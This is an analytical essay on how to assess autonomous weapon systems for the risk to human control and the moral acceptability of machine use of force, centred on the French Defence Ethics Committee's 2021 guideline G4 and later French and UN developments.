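# Assessing the Risk to Human Control and the Acceptability of Machine Use of Force in Autonomous Weapons

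## Autonomous weapons, human control and the two questions an assessment asks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against incoming missiles. According to Taddeo and Blanchard's *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the debate over them started in the early 2000s and took off in 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons and the campaign group Human Rights Watch published a report against them. States have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty. In November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states gave their experts two more years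 to draft a text and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

Meanwhile, a government that develops or buys an autonomous weapon has to judge it. In April 2021 the French Defence Ethics Committee, which advises France's minister for the armed forces, called for a systematic assessment of both the risk of a change in human control over the weapon and the acceptability of assigning the use of force to a machine. People easily confuse the two, partly because they use the word "control" for both.

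### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, has defended US warships at close range since 1980. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the weapon, Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, then checks whether it has destroyed them, all by itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so a full load lasts about twenty seconds. A sailor switches the system on and can stop it, but nobody chooses which target it fires at.

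Two steps in that sequence, selecting a target and applying force to it, are the weapon's critical functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, bases its definition of autonomous weapons on them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person activates the weapon, sensor readings trigger force whenever they match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where, and most of the difficulties with these weapons come from this uncertainty.

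A weapon can fit this definition without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen, however sophisticated their software. It also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets or actions to a person who formally decides.

Some real attacks are hard to classify under the definition. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reported that the drone was programmed to fly to the station and that an AI system then chose the precise target on the approach, probably propane tanks. The definition does not settle whether the target was the station, which a person selected and the software merely aimed at, or the tanks, which the software selected.

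Governments have also defined these weapons in ways that suit them. Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions. The British one, from 2018, required a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction". The French one, from 2016, required a total absence of human supervision and added that such weapons did not yet exist. The Dutch one covered only weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch. None of the three covers Phalanx. A government that uses such a definition can renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns or plans to build.

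More recent drafting is broader. States negotiate under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This includes systems whose target parameters a person has set beforehand, which matters because somebody always sets them.

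### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Specialists describe a person as "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until that person has looked at a specific target and ordered the attack. Such a weapon is remote-controlled and falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A person "on the loop" supervises a weapon that selects targets and fires by itself. The supervisor can veto an attack or switch the system off, but if they do nothing, the attack goes ahead. In a third arrangement, a person only sets limits beforehand on the type of target, the area and the time, and has no further say after launch. Someone who lays a mine is in that position.

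The first arrangement can give the user less control than it appears to. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) borrow a finer scale from the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and colleagues. At one end, the user deliberates about every target before any use of force. Next, the user picks from a list that the system has drawn up. Then the system picks and the user approves. At the far end, the system picks and fires, and the user can only cancel. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if a user in the middle of the scale merely rubber-stamps what the software has calculated, the result is an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one, which an assessor will miss by asking only whether a human pressed the button.

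### Control beyond the button

Human control is better understood as the ability of people to understand, direct, limit and stop a weapon's use of force, and they exercise much of it before the weapon fires. Designers can build in control by restricting the target profile, for example to incoming missiles, or by adding a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down when it leaves its permitted area. Commanders can specify the targets, the area and the hours of operation. They can also control the surroundings, as air-defence crews already do when they use radar and radio to keep civilian ships and aircraft out of the zone. Operators exercise the remaining control during the operation, by watching and intervening.

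These measures can partly substitute for one another. Operators cannot supervise a weapon if an enemy jams the radio link, so a weapon that may face jamming needs a narrower target profile and a dependable fail-safe. A crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot examine each one in time, so it must also rely more on limits set earlier. But Boulanin and colleagues argue that design restrictions do not replace the judgement of the people who launch a specific attack, because designers cannot foresee its circumstances.

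Diplomats and campaigners call the required standard "meaningful human control". Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper with Richard Moyes of the organisation Article 36 as co-author, derives it from two premises. A machine that applies force with no human control at all is broadly considered unacceptable. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding or awareness of the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. The paper then names what control needs:

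- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The list has no thresholds. Roff acknowledges this, saying that "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept needs further definition and that where to draw the line is a political matter. The formula in Boulanin and colleagues is more usable for assessing an actual weapon, because its two conditions at least suggest what evidence to look for. The user must be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack.

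Control can also weaken while every formal arrangement stays in place. The best-known mechanism is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Good performance can make this worse, because the more reliable operators believe a system is, the less attention they pay to it, especially when they have several tasks at once. Operators can also make the opposite error and ignore correct alarms after seeing many false ones. A third problem is the sudden handover, when a person who has been passively monitoring has to grasp a crisis within seconds. Boulanin and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot abruptly passed control back to the pilots.

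So supervision takes people, and possibly more of them than buyers of autonomous systems hope. Boulanin and colleagues quote a rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the size of a safe crew:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of humans needed, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads on those vehicles. The formula adds one person as a safety officer, so two armed drones with one weapon each would need five people.

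### Three rules of humanitarian law

People who use autonomous weapons remain bound by international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, whatever the machine does. Three of its rules come up often. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require planners and operators to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be disproportionate.

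An ordinary attacker applies these rules to a known target. The user of an autonomous weapon has to apply them at activation and, in the ICRC's reading, to every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. The difficulty depends on the target. A submarine's acoustic signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's, but a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have borrowed will also match the trucks of fleeing civilians. People are harder still to target lawfully, because a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound, and laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as raising one. Proportionality adds a different problem, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit that a programmer could encode.

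Boulanin and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether better technology could remove these obstacles. Some thought machines might one day comply with the rules with little human control during an attack, while others thought the law requires human judgement however good the machine is. Both groups agreed that, in practice, users must at least control the weapon's parameters, its environment and its interaction with people.

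### Two separate questions

An assessor first asks how likely people are to lose control of the weapon. This question is largely factual, and tests, exercises and accident records help answer it, but someone has to decide how much control is enough. An alteration of human control is any change in the machine, the operator or the organisation that weakens control, even if a person is still formally in charge. The assessor therefore has to examine the operator and the organisation as well as the hardware.

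The second question is whether it is morally acceptable for people to give this use of force to a machine, even if they keep control. Some ethical approaches focus on results, chiefly whether civilians face more or less risk, while others focus on the process and hold that a person must make the decision to kill. Taddeo and Blanchard explain why better engineering does not weaken the second kind of objection. More refined machines might in principle satisfy the legal rules, but an objection based on the dignity of the person killed does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is.

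A weapon can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Suppose a ship's gun is authorised to fire only at missiles, a use that hardly anyone considers morally wrong. If a software update has widened its target profile without the crew's knowledge, the gun passes the moral test but fails the factual test of human control. Now suppose the same gun, with the fault repaired, covers a fenced strip of front line where only enemy soldiers can be. It fires at human figures for one hour, while a rested operator watches and can stop it the moment somebody surrenders. Human control is then about as good as it can be, but anyone who believes that a machine must never select a human being to kill will still reject this use.

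The second case may be rarer in war than in theory. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on all autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, and bases this largely on the first question. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

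Acceptability, in this sense of moral permissibility, also differs from acceptance, which is whether people approve. A survey can measure acceptance but cannot show that a weapon is permissible, since a frightened public may welcome a weapon that it would be wrong to use, and soldiers may distrust one that would spare lives. Still, the law gives public opinion some standing. The Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, appeals to "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Establishing what the public conscience dictates probably requires asking the public at some point.

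### What people can still change at each stage

Both questions come up repeatedly over a weapon's life cycle, with fewer options each time. Boulanin and colleagues use a list of phases from a 2018 UN expert report. The list starts before any research and ends after the attack. It includes the legal review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon could lawfully be used.

| Stage | What happens | What people can still change |
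|---|---|---|
| Study | The armed forces set requirements | Whether to build the weapon at all, and whether it may target people |
| Research and development | Engineers fix the technical characteristics | Sensors, software, target profile, fail-safes, operator's display, means of stopping an attack |
| Acquisition | Testing, evaluation and final legal review | Whether to accept, reject or return the weapon, and on what conditions of use |
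| Deployment | Training, procedures and mission planning | Target types, area, duration, rules of engagement and crew, within what the design allows |
| Use | Activation until the attack ends | Veto, cancellation or shutdown, if the link works and time permits |
| After use | Assessment of the effects | Later orders, training and versions of the weapon |

An operator can use a stop command only if the weapon was designed with one, and a commander can limit a mission to one hour only if the weapon has a timer or a link. Boulanin and colleagues therefore object to treating the phases as a series of equally important checkpoints. They would start from the specific attack, work out what the user will need to know and do then, and derive the requirements for design, testing and training from that.

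Machine learning can undermine the testing and legal review done before a weapon is fielded. The ICRC points to weapons whose functioning can change after activation, so that they apply force in ways the user did not foresee. The weapon in the field would then behave differently from the one that engineers tested and lawyers reviewed.

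## The French Defence Ethics Committee's guideline of 2021

France's minister for the armed forces, Florence Parly, created the Defence Ethics Committee on 10 January 2020 and asked it that day for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. The committee is purely advisory and has eighteen members, all appointed by the minister. Its first chair was Bernard Pêcheur of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The other members included former heads of the armed forces and of the army, serving officers, a neurologist, a historian, an engineer from the national aerospace research centre, a banker and officials of the defence procurement agency. None came from a humanitarian organisation or a disarmament campaign.

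The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) contains six principles and 25 guidelines. The members wanted a grid that political and military leaders could apply to any weapon, rather than a judgement on each one. They set no time horizon for it because weapon systems stay in service for decades while the technology in them changes quickly. They also distrusted the word "autonomy". They argue that no machine sets its own rules, because people wrote the rules in its software, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules", and that people remain responsible for what a weapon does because it is a thing.

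### Fully and partially autonomous weapons

The committee distinguishes two kinds of weapon system. The first, a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), is programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, "beyond a determined framework of use", and can compute decisions without human command assessing the situation. The committee wants France to refuse to use, make or export such weapons. It argues that they would break the chain of command and conflict with a constitutional principle, the state's freedom of action in using its armed forces. They would also give no assurance of compliance with humanitarian law, and would contradict the honour, dignity, restraint and humanity to which French soldiers commit themselves. The committee also expects that giving a machine the task of opening fire could cause an identity crisis among soldiers.

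The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* defines a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) in two parts. First, the command may assign the weapon tasks such as identification, classification, interception and engagement, within limits of time and space, after assessing the situation and under its own responsibility. Second, the weapon must have safeguards or built-in features to prevent failure, misuse, and the command's giving up its duties to assess the situation and report. The French abbreviation is SALIA, for lethal weapon systems "integrating autonomy", which is perhaps more accurate because it does not suggest that the autonomy is slight.

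The list of tasks includes engagement, so a PALWS may fire without anyone approving the particular shot. Many weapons in this class are therefore autonomous by the ICRC's definition. The committee acknowledges in an appendix that some of what French military doctrine calls "semi-autonomous" would count as autonomous for the ICRC.

The framework of use limits what a PALWS may do. Under guideline G6, the command defines for each mission the target, the limits in space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement, and the weapon must be unable to leave that framework unless the chain of command intervenes. In an emergency, the chain of command must explicitly validate any new framework (G7). Without prior validation, one PALWS may not pass to another a mission that departs from the original framework (G8). The committee also requires five guarantees, the "5 Cs", before it accepts such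 weapons: command, risk control, compliance with the law, competence of the people involved, and confidence in the technology.

At the lower end of the scope, the committee also excludes remotely piloted drones, as well as sea mines and proximity fuzes, which it treats as simple mechanisms. It leaves out decision-support systems, an omission that matters for target-recommendation software, but includes cyber weapons with lethal effects, for example against a hospital or a power plant. The place of ship defences like the Phalanx gun is less clear. The committee uses Phalanx to illustrate how hard it would be to assign responsibility after an accident with a PALWS. But *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021), an article by a committee member, classes some air-defence systems as merely automated because they always react to the same stimulus in the same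 way.

### Whether the ban covers anything

The earlier objection to narrow official definitions applies to this scheme too, and much supports the complaint that France has renounced something nobody wanted and approved nearly everything else. The French military's own definition, which the committee reprints, describes a fully autonomous system as one that is not subordinate to the chain of command and that nobody can control or deactivate. In July 2020 the deputies Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde concluded in a report for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that a fully autonomous lethal weapon was of no operational interest to the forces. Jeangène Vilmer agrees that full autonomy would make a weapon unpredictable and thus "militarily useless". Yet his list of existing weapons that could count as PALWS includes the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which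 are loitering munitions (armed drones that wait over an area for a target), as well as American bombs that coordinate with one another and the drone warship Sea Hunter.

He calls the complaint "a legitimate concern" and answers that the committee did not mean to legitimise any class of weapon. He argues that people treat "autonomous" as a yes-or-no property, whereas armed forces will add autonomy by degrees, so the useful debate is about partially autonomous weapons, whose legitimacy depends on criteria. The committee also has military reasons for not ruling these weapons out. Missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound, or a swarm of small armed drones, leave little time for a human to decide. Machines can go ahead of soldiers where there may be roadside bombs or chemical contamination. France may also one day face an enemy that uses fully autonomous weapons, and would have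 to counter them without using any itself.

This answer seems fair within its limits, but if the ban covers almost no weapons, everything depends on the criteria and how well someone uses them to assess the permitted weapons.

The line between permitted and forbidden weapons is also less firm than it looks. A weapon is forbidden only if it can change its rules beyond its framework. The committee expects that some PALWS will carry learning software able to change their own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission, and says only that the chain of command prevails there too. An adaptable weapon's class therefore depends partly on how loosely the commander has drafted the framework. The committee also concedes that it cannot rule out exceptional cases in which overriding the specifications would bring an operational advantage and "be an acceptable option to military command". It concludes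 that the line must rest on technical and organisational safeguards, such as certification and design features, and not only on users' good conduct. A footnote reports that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a person would have had to program that ability. If they are right, the forbidden class may be empty by definition.

### What G4 asks for

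Guideline G4 applies to the permitted class. It covers "the risks of alteration in human control" and the question of whether "assigning use of force to a machine" is acceptable. The committee writes that these "should be systematically assessed during research, design, development and use of PALWS".

In guideline G4, "risks" means that the assessor has to look ahead rather than wait for an accident. "Alteration" is broader than loss and includes mere inattention. "Assigning" reflects a distinction the committee draws elsewhere: a commander delegates part of their authority to a subordinate but assigns a task to a machine, which takes on no authority. "Systematically" presumably means for every such weapon, not just those that have already raised concern. The four stages run from the laboratory to the battlefield, although the committee lists G4 among its guidelines "for use".

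The sentence has no subject, however. Nobody in it does the assessing.

### Five ways in which control may change

Just before G4, the committee lists five ways in which PALWS could alter soldiers' control.

Automation disrupts how soldiers normally notice errors and lets their attention wander. The committee calls the resulting automation bias "legitimization risk".

People may also develop what the committee calls an "addiction" to automation. An operator who has relied on the system for months may refuse to take over, or may no longer feel able to deal with a very complex situation. Regular practice without the automation might help more than a better warning light, since such an operator might already see that something is wrong.

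The next item is misunderstanding, in which the operator misreads the system's behaviour and wrongly predicts its next step. It can result from too little information, too much information, or a plan the operator already has in mind. The committee also lists cognitive biases as causes, such as confirmation bias (noticing mainly what fits one's expectations) and attention tunnelling (fixing on one thing and missing the rest).

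The fourth item concerns designers more than operators. People can remain responsible for decisions only if they can exercise control, so designers must not treat them as a last resort for when automated functions "don't know what to do". Treating people this way again raises the problem of sudden handover.

The last is "the gradual extraction of human beings" as responses get faster. This may be the hardest to catch in a single review, because each cut in reaction time can look reasonable by itself. An assessor would have to compare how many seconds the operator had in successive versions of a weapon.

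The list is mostly about psychology, and an assessor who relied on it alone would miss dangers that the committee describes under other headings. An enemy could take control of a weapon through a cyberattack and change its targeting functions. Software that learns during a mission could produce behaviour outside the framework of use. Forces could receive new functions before they have trained to use them. Soldiers distanced from the action by automation could feel less involved in the decision to open fire. All of these weaken human control, and G4 is broad enough to cover them.

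### Acceptable to whom, and in which situation

The committee says much less about the other half of G4. It names three groups that may object to a PALWS: people where the fighting takes place, French society, and French soldiers whose own ethics conflict with the weapon. Their confidence could suffer from feeling watched by weapons, fear for their safety, the absence of a human in the loop, or worry about technical error.

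It then suggests that acceptability varies with the operation, and gives three examples. The first is "target neutralisation", which it lists without comment. The second is reprisals for an attack on French forces or on civilians, which "might be more acceptable". (The committee probably means responses in general, but "reprisal" is an unfortunate word because in the law of armed conflict it means an otherwise unlawful act in response to an enemy's violation.) The third is destroying a possibly manned vehicle that has entered a forbidden zone, which could be legitimate if there are sufficient guarantees against collateral damage.

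Both passages appear under the heading "moral acceptability", but the first is about acceptance. The committee treats objections chiefly as a risk to the legitimacy of operations and does not discuss whether the objectors might be right. The three examples come closer to the moral question, but they give no principle that an assessor could apply to another case. An earlier attack might make people angrier and so more tolerant of a machine firing, but that is acceptance again. The attack might also show that the target is hostile, which would be a real moral reason, but one that applies just as much to a human gunner. The moral arguments about dignity and about who may decide to kill need separate treatment.

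### A boat enters a closed zone

Appendix 5 of the opinion lists sixteen questions for officials to examine when they acquire a PALWS. The example of the possibly manned vehicle is a good test of them. Suppose that France has closed the water around a naval base to all shipping and has placed a PALWS there. A small boat enters the closed area two kilometres from the base, travelling at 40 knots. It will reach the base in about a minute and a half.

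The committee first asks how people will designate the targets. If the rule is "anything inside the zone", the weapon will fire on a fisherman who strays in with a broken compass, although entering closed water does not by itself make a civilian a lawful target. The designers will therefore probably add criteria, and the committee next asks which ones. Size, speed, heading and a missing identification signal are all measurable, but none of them shows who is on board, or whether anyone is. The committee then asks whether the system can estimate collateral damage. Its own condition is ambiguous here, because it is unclear whether a civilian at the helm counts as collateral damage. If so, nobody can give the guarantee without first finding out who is in the boat. If only bystanders count, the guarantee is easy to give on an empty stretch of water, but it does not protect civilians on the targeted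 boat.

Next come five questions about opening fire:

- Should the system be able to fire without human intervention, and if so, on enemies or only on enemy systems? A remote-controlled boat full of explosives is an enemy system. A boat with a crew is also a group of people, and a "possibly manned" one could be either. The cautious answer is to treat it as manned and require a person's approval.
- Is the system meant to take over from soldiers, for instance when their attention is saturated? If ten boats come at once, the answer may have to be yes. But then the weapon gets a free hand at the moment when the operator is least able to check it.
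- How late can the chain of command still cancel? With ninety seconds in total, a procedure that takes a minute to reach an officer leaves very little margin. A warning shot or a barrier might buy more time than better software.
- What happens if there is doubt about the target or about collateral damage? Holding fire and alerting the operator sounds right. Yet if the system does so only in doubtful cases, the operator has become the last resort against which the committee warns.
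- At which points must machine and soldier communicate? The command has to hand over the framework beforehand, and the system has to report anything unexpected. A hospital ship in distress would be a reason to change the framework, and under G7 the chain of command must validate the change.

The three questions on human factors cover how well the system must help people understand it, how much mental load it puts on them, and what training they get. For the boat, the operator needs a display that takes a few seconds to read and shows which criteria the boat has met and how certain the classification is, rather than just a red square.

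Under upgradability, the committee asks about databases and machine learning. The base might keep a library of local fishing boats that somebody would have to update. There is also the question of whether the system should keep learning during the mission. In the body of the opinion, the committee advises reserving machine learning for off-line use, so that people retain control over the data and changes to the system. In G9, which is weaker, it asks only for clearly specified conditions.

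The last group of questions covers reliability and begins with a loss of communication. The attacker jams the link just as the boat crosses the line. If the weapon carries on within its last framework, it may kill people when nobody can cancel the attack. If it goes on standby, anyone with a jammer can stop it from defending the zone. French military doctrine for semi-autonomous systems, which the committee reprints, requires them to comply strictly with the last framework the command gave, which may include returning or going on standby. The committee mentions self-destruction as one option when the link breaks. This base might reasonably hold fire on anything possibly manned and keep a human gun crew nearby, at extra cost. Answering the remaining questions, about the reliability of each function and procedures for a lost sensor or tracking signal, would require test data.

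The questions work well for exposing choices that a programme team might otherwise make without noticing, but they include no standard for judging whether an answer is good enough. Nearly all of them concern control. Only the question about firing on enemies without human intervention touches on acceptability, and none covers what soldiers, the French public or the people living near the base would think.

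### Where the assessment enters procurement

The committee wants the phases of a French weapons programme to systematically cover four risks: distancing, alteration of human control, the acceptability of assigning force to a machine, and loss of national control over the weapon. G16 calls for a method of analysing risks, functions and values "from the very beginning of the military requirement specification", including for off-the-shelf devices and software. Including these products is sensible because a ministry that buys a finished product has had no say in its design. The method would set out the ethical risks of each function separately. For targeting and opening fire, the committee asks whether people can legitimately assign this function to the machine, and on what basis.

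Later in the programme, risk analyses should assess the weapon against French constitutional and military ethical principles (G12). Before the weapon enters service, and throughout its life, the ministry should validate its decision-making functions technically and operationally (G13). Engineers should build in ways for people to keep control, including emergency deactivation if necessary (G17), although the committee adds that a stop device is just one of several possible safeguards and that choosing one must be well justified. It also suggests constant communication, geographical tracking and orders that the operator has to confirm by two different means. Critical functions need a formal qualification process that also makes it possible to investigate incidents afterwards (G18). Operational experience should be reported back to the technical and legal authorities (G14).

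France already conducts a legal review during preparation, production and operational use, and repeats it when obsolescence or an innovation changes the weapon's functions in a way that could call the earlier legal opinion into question (G15). Under G18, commanders may change a mission by themselves, but a change in the weapon's whole field of employment has to go through a regulated technical and operational process. Moving the harbour weapon from the naval base to a busy strait would change its field of employment and therefore require this process, even if its code stayed the same.

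The opinion comes closest to a method for measuring risk in one paragraph about functions that use artificial intelligence. The committee reports a suggestion to consider each function's potential impact and level of supervision together, with the most extensive qualification for functions that have a strong impact and little supervision. In the harbour, image stabilisation needs little supervision because a failure would rarely hurt anyone. Classifying boats has a strong impact, but an operator may have time to check the result. Firing during a mass attack combines a strong impact with almost no supervision, so it should receive most of the testing effort.

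This is a useful way to set priorities, but the committee's own list of alterations shows a weakness in it. A system may be closely supervised on paper while the supervisor is tired, overloaded or long since convinced that the machine is always right. An assessor who enters "supervised" in the table because the manual provides for an operator will underrate the risk. Assessors would have to judge the level of supervision by watching real crews at work.

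### What an assessor still lacks

The committee gives no scale for alteration of control or for acceptability, so two assessors could not compare their results, and one assessor could not show that a weapon has become worse. Control is altered to some degree whether a crew fails to catch one wrong target in a hundred or one in five, but the committee sets no threshold for judging whether either rate is tolerable.

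The committee also does not say who judges acceptability under G4, or whether that person may belong to the team building the weapon. It does give some other tasks to particular people. The command must evaluate the consequences of lethal actions (G5), and experts in military capability planning would receive the risk method.

Most importantly, the guideline has no rule for when France should reject PALWS. The committee says that France should contemplate them only if "all the guarantees of their correct use are met", but it sets no test for any of the five guarantees, so a ministry can declare them met. It also insists that the risk analysis should involve "no a priori exclusion of scientific and technological advances" and allows for "possible acceptable departures from set principles".

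Some of this restraint is defensible. A single number would hardly suit a ship's gun, a drone swarm and a cyber weapon, and a committee of eighteen part-time advisers was perhaps not the right body to set one. In G16 the committee effectively asks the ministry to produce the missing method, so the value of G4 depends largely on how the ministry responded.

### What has happened since

The ministry's first reaction committed it to little. ActuIA, a French news site, reported that the ministry condemned any desire to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons, and that the minister would comment once her departments had absorbed the committee's conclusions. Jeangène Vilmer quotes Parly as saying in May 2021 that France "will always say no to killer robots". Her statement concerned fully autonomous weapons, whose prohibition was not in dispute. The ministry does not seem to have later replied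 to the 25 guidelines point by point.

The distinction has lasted longer in diplomacy. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, France (2024) proposed a two-tier treaty. It would prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, along with weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause superfluous injury, or whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate and control. States would regulate the remaining autonomous weapons through legal reviews, risk assessments, training and "sufficient human control" over the whole life cycle. The proposed ban is worded more broadly than the committee's, but the additions largely restate existing law.

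The submission spells out what sufficient control involves. People must understand the weapon well enough to predict and explain its behaviour, set the framework of the mission, monitor the weapon's reliability, approve substantial changes and remain able to exercise legal judgement. It also lists loss of control among the risks that states should reduce. This is more concrete than G4, but the submission gives no measure of "sufficient" and omits the half of the guideline that concerns acceptability. The same year, France voted for a UN resolution on these weapons that Austria and other states had sponsored, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

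The committee returned to the subject in January 2025, after the ministry had adopted a new AI strategy and founded an agency for defence AI. Its new advice, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces* (2025), covers much more than weapons, including the decision-support software that the committee had set aside in 2021. The committee writes that defining "the necessary and sufficient level of human control" is a complex issue that depends on people's fatigue, stress and skill, on the transparency of the technology, and on how fast and complicated the situation is. It recommends ergonomic studies under real operational conditions, including degraded ones (guideline 5), which would be a practical way to investigate several of the alterations listed in 2021. It also wants commanders to treat an operator's doubts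 about a machine's result as legitimate.

The new opinion is even further from setting a fixed threshold. Requirements should be proportionate to the expected benefits and the risks (guideline 2), and "the criteria for accepting automaticity are dictated by the circumstances" (guideline 6), so commanders should be able to adjust the level of automation. The members argue that it must be possible to automate certain tasks in a saturation attack. This is understandable from a military point of view, but it means that the level of human control assessors review may differ from the level used in an attack, and that testing the system at one setting gives them little information about the others. The committee adds that evaluating risks and accepting or refusing them must remain a human task, but again it does not specify the level of risk at which people should refuse.

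By 2026 some members of parliament had lost patience with the scheme. In June the deputy Pierre Pribetich presented a report supporting a binding treaty to the National Assembly's European affairs committee. Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des affaires européennes*, says the criterion that separates the two classes is too formal and can be circumvented. He argues that states could build weapons just below the line and keep the ability to switch quickly to more autonomy in wartime. He compares such states, with reservations, to countries that stay just short of a nuclear weapon.

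The debate on his report also showed that people read the 2021 opinion differently. Pribetich writes that weapons in the permitted class leave the final decision to engage to a human, although the committee's definition allows the command to assign engagement to the machine. He gave a remotely guided missile as an example, but the committee had excluded remotely operated systems. A deputy from another party said that French doctrine guarantees a "human in the loop" for every weapon. Constance Le Grip, of the presidential camp, wanted the resolution to refer to "appropriate" human control because "effective" control suggested direct and continuous intervention. Pribetich replied that effective control requires a person who understands the system and its limits, can detect its errors, has the time and means to intervene, and has the power to stop it. The deputies rejected the change to "appropriate"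 but adopted another of Le Grip's amendments, which exempts the permitted class from the resolution's definition of autonomous weapons. They also asked for a public and transparent clarification of the French position.

*Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a master's project at the French business school EGE, made a similar request the same year. It urges France to define effective human control and to set a minimum below which a weapon is no longer lawful. It proposes judging the quality of control over the whole decision cycle instead of requiring one human approval at the end. As of December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have published such a minimum or any method for carrying out G4. It may have one internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether any French weapon has gone through the assessment, who conducted it, or whether a weapon has ever failed.

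## Moral arguments about giving machines the use of force

The French committee wanted someone to assess whether giving a machine the use of force is acceptable, but it gave no principle for deciding. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several. An assessor most needs to know whether a better machine would remove each objection.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins test objections by imagining a weapon that achieves a just war aim with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and its own side. Objections that still count against using this weapon are categorical (they say "deontological"), while the rest depend on the machine's performance. Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, makes a similar distinction by asking first "can they do it" and then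 "should they do it".

Some duty-based objections are not categorical in this sense. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, class the objection that autonomous weapons would likely breach humanitarian law as duty-based, because attackers have a duty to protect civilians. But a machine that reliably protected civilians would fulfil that duty, so this objection depends on how well the machine performs.

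### Fewer war crimes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Schieman, writing in the journal *Existenz*, summarises the reasoning, which comes down to this:

1. Soldiers often break the law of armed conflict.
2. A robot does not have to be perfect. It only has to break the law less often than soldiers do.
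3. Engineers might be able to build such robots.
4. Therefore they should develop them.

Arkin based the first premise mainly on a survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, an essay sympathetic to Arkin, describes as "staggering" both the number of admitted and unreported war crimes in the survey and the soldiers' ignorance of what a war crime is. Arkin supported the third premise by proposing an "ethical governor", software that blocks any action it classifies as unlawful. A robot also has no life to lose. Heyns gives the example of a soldier who shoots an unknown person out of fear, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon.

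Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, doubts that engineers can translate the law into software. The law allows an attack on a civilian only while that civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. ICRC guidance sets three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause sufficient harm, cause that harm directly, and be designed to support one side against the other. A shopkeeper who shoots at soldiers to stop them from murdering his family does not meet the third condition, though a camera might record the same movements from him as from a guerrilla.

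That difficulty may shrink as technology improves. Asaro's better reply is that Arkin makes the wrong comparison. If software recognises civilians better than people do, it can advise a human operator without being able to fire. An operator at a safe distance is also less likely to shoot out of fear. So an assessor should compare the weapon with the best available human team using the same software, rather than with a frightened infantryman. This reply is convincing for slow operations, but much less so for a missile that arrives within seconds or a drone whose link is jammed. Keeping a human operator would also bring less benefit if the operator simply deferred to the software.

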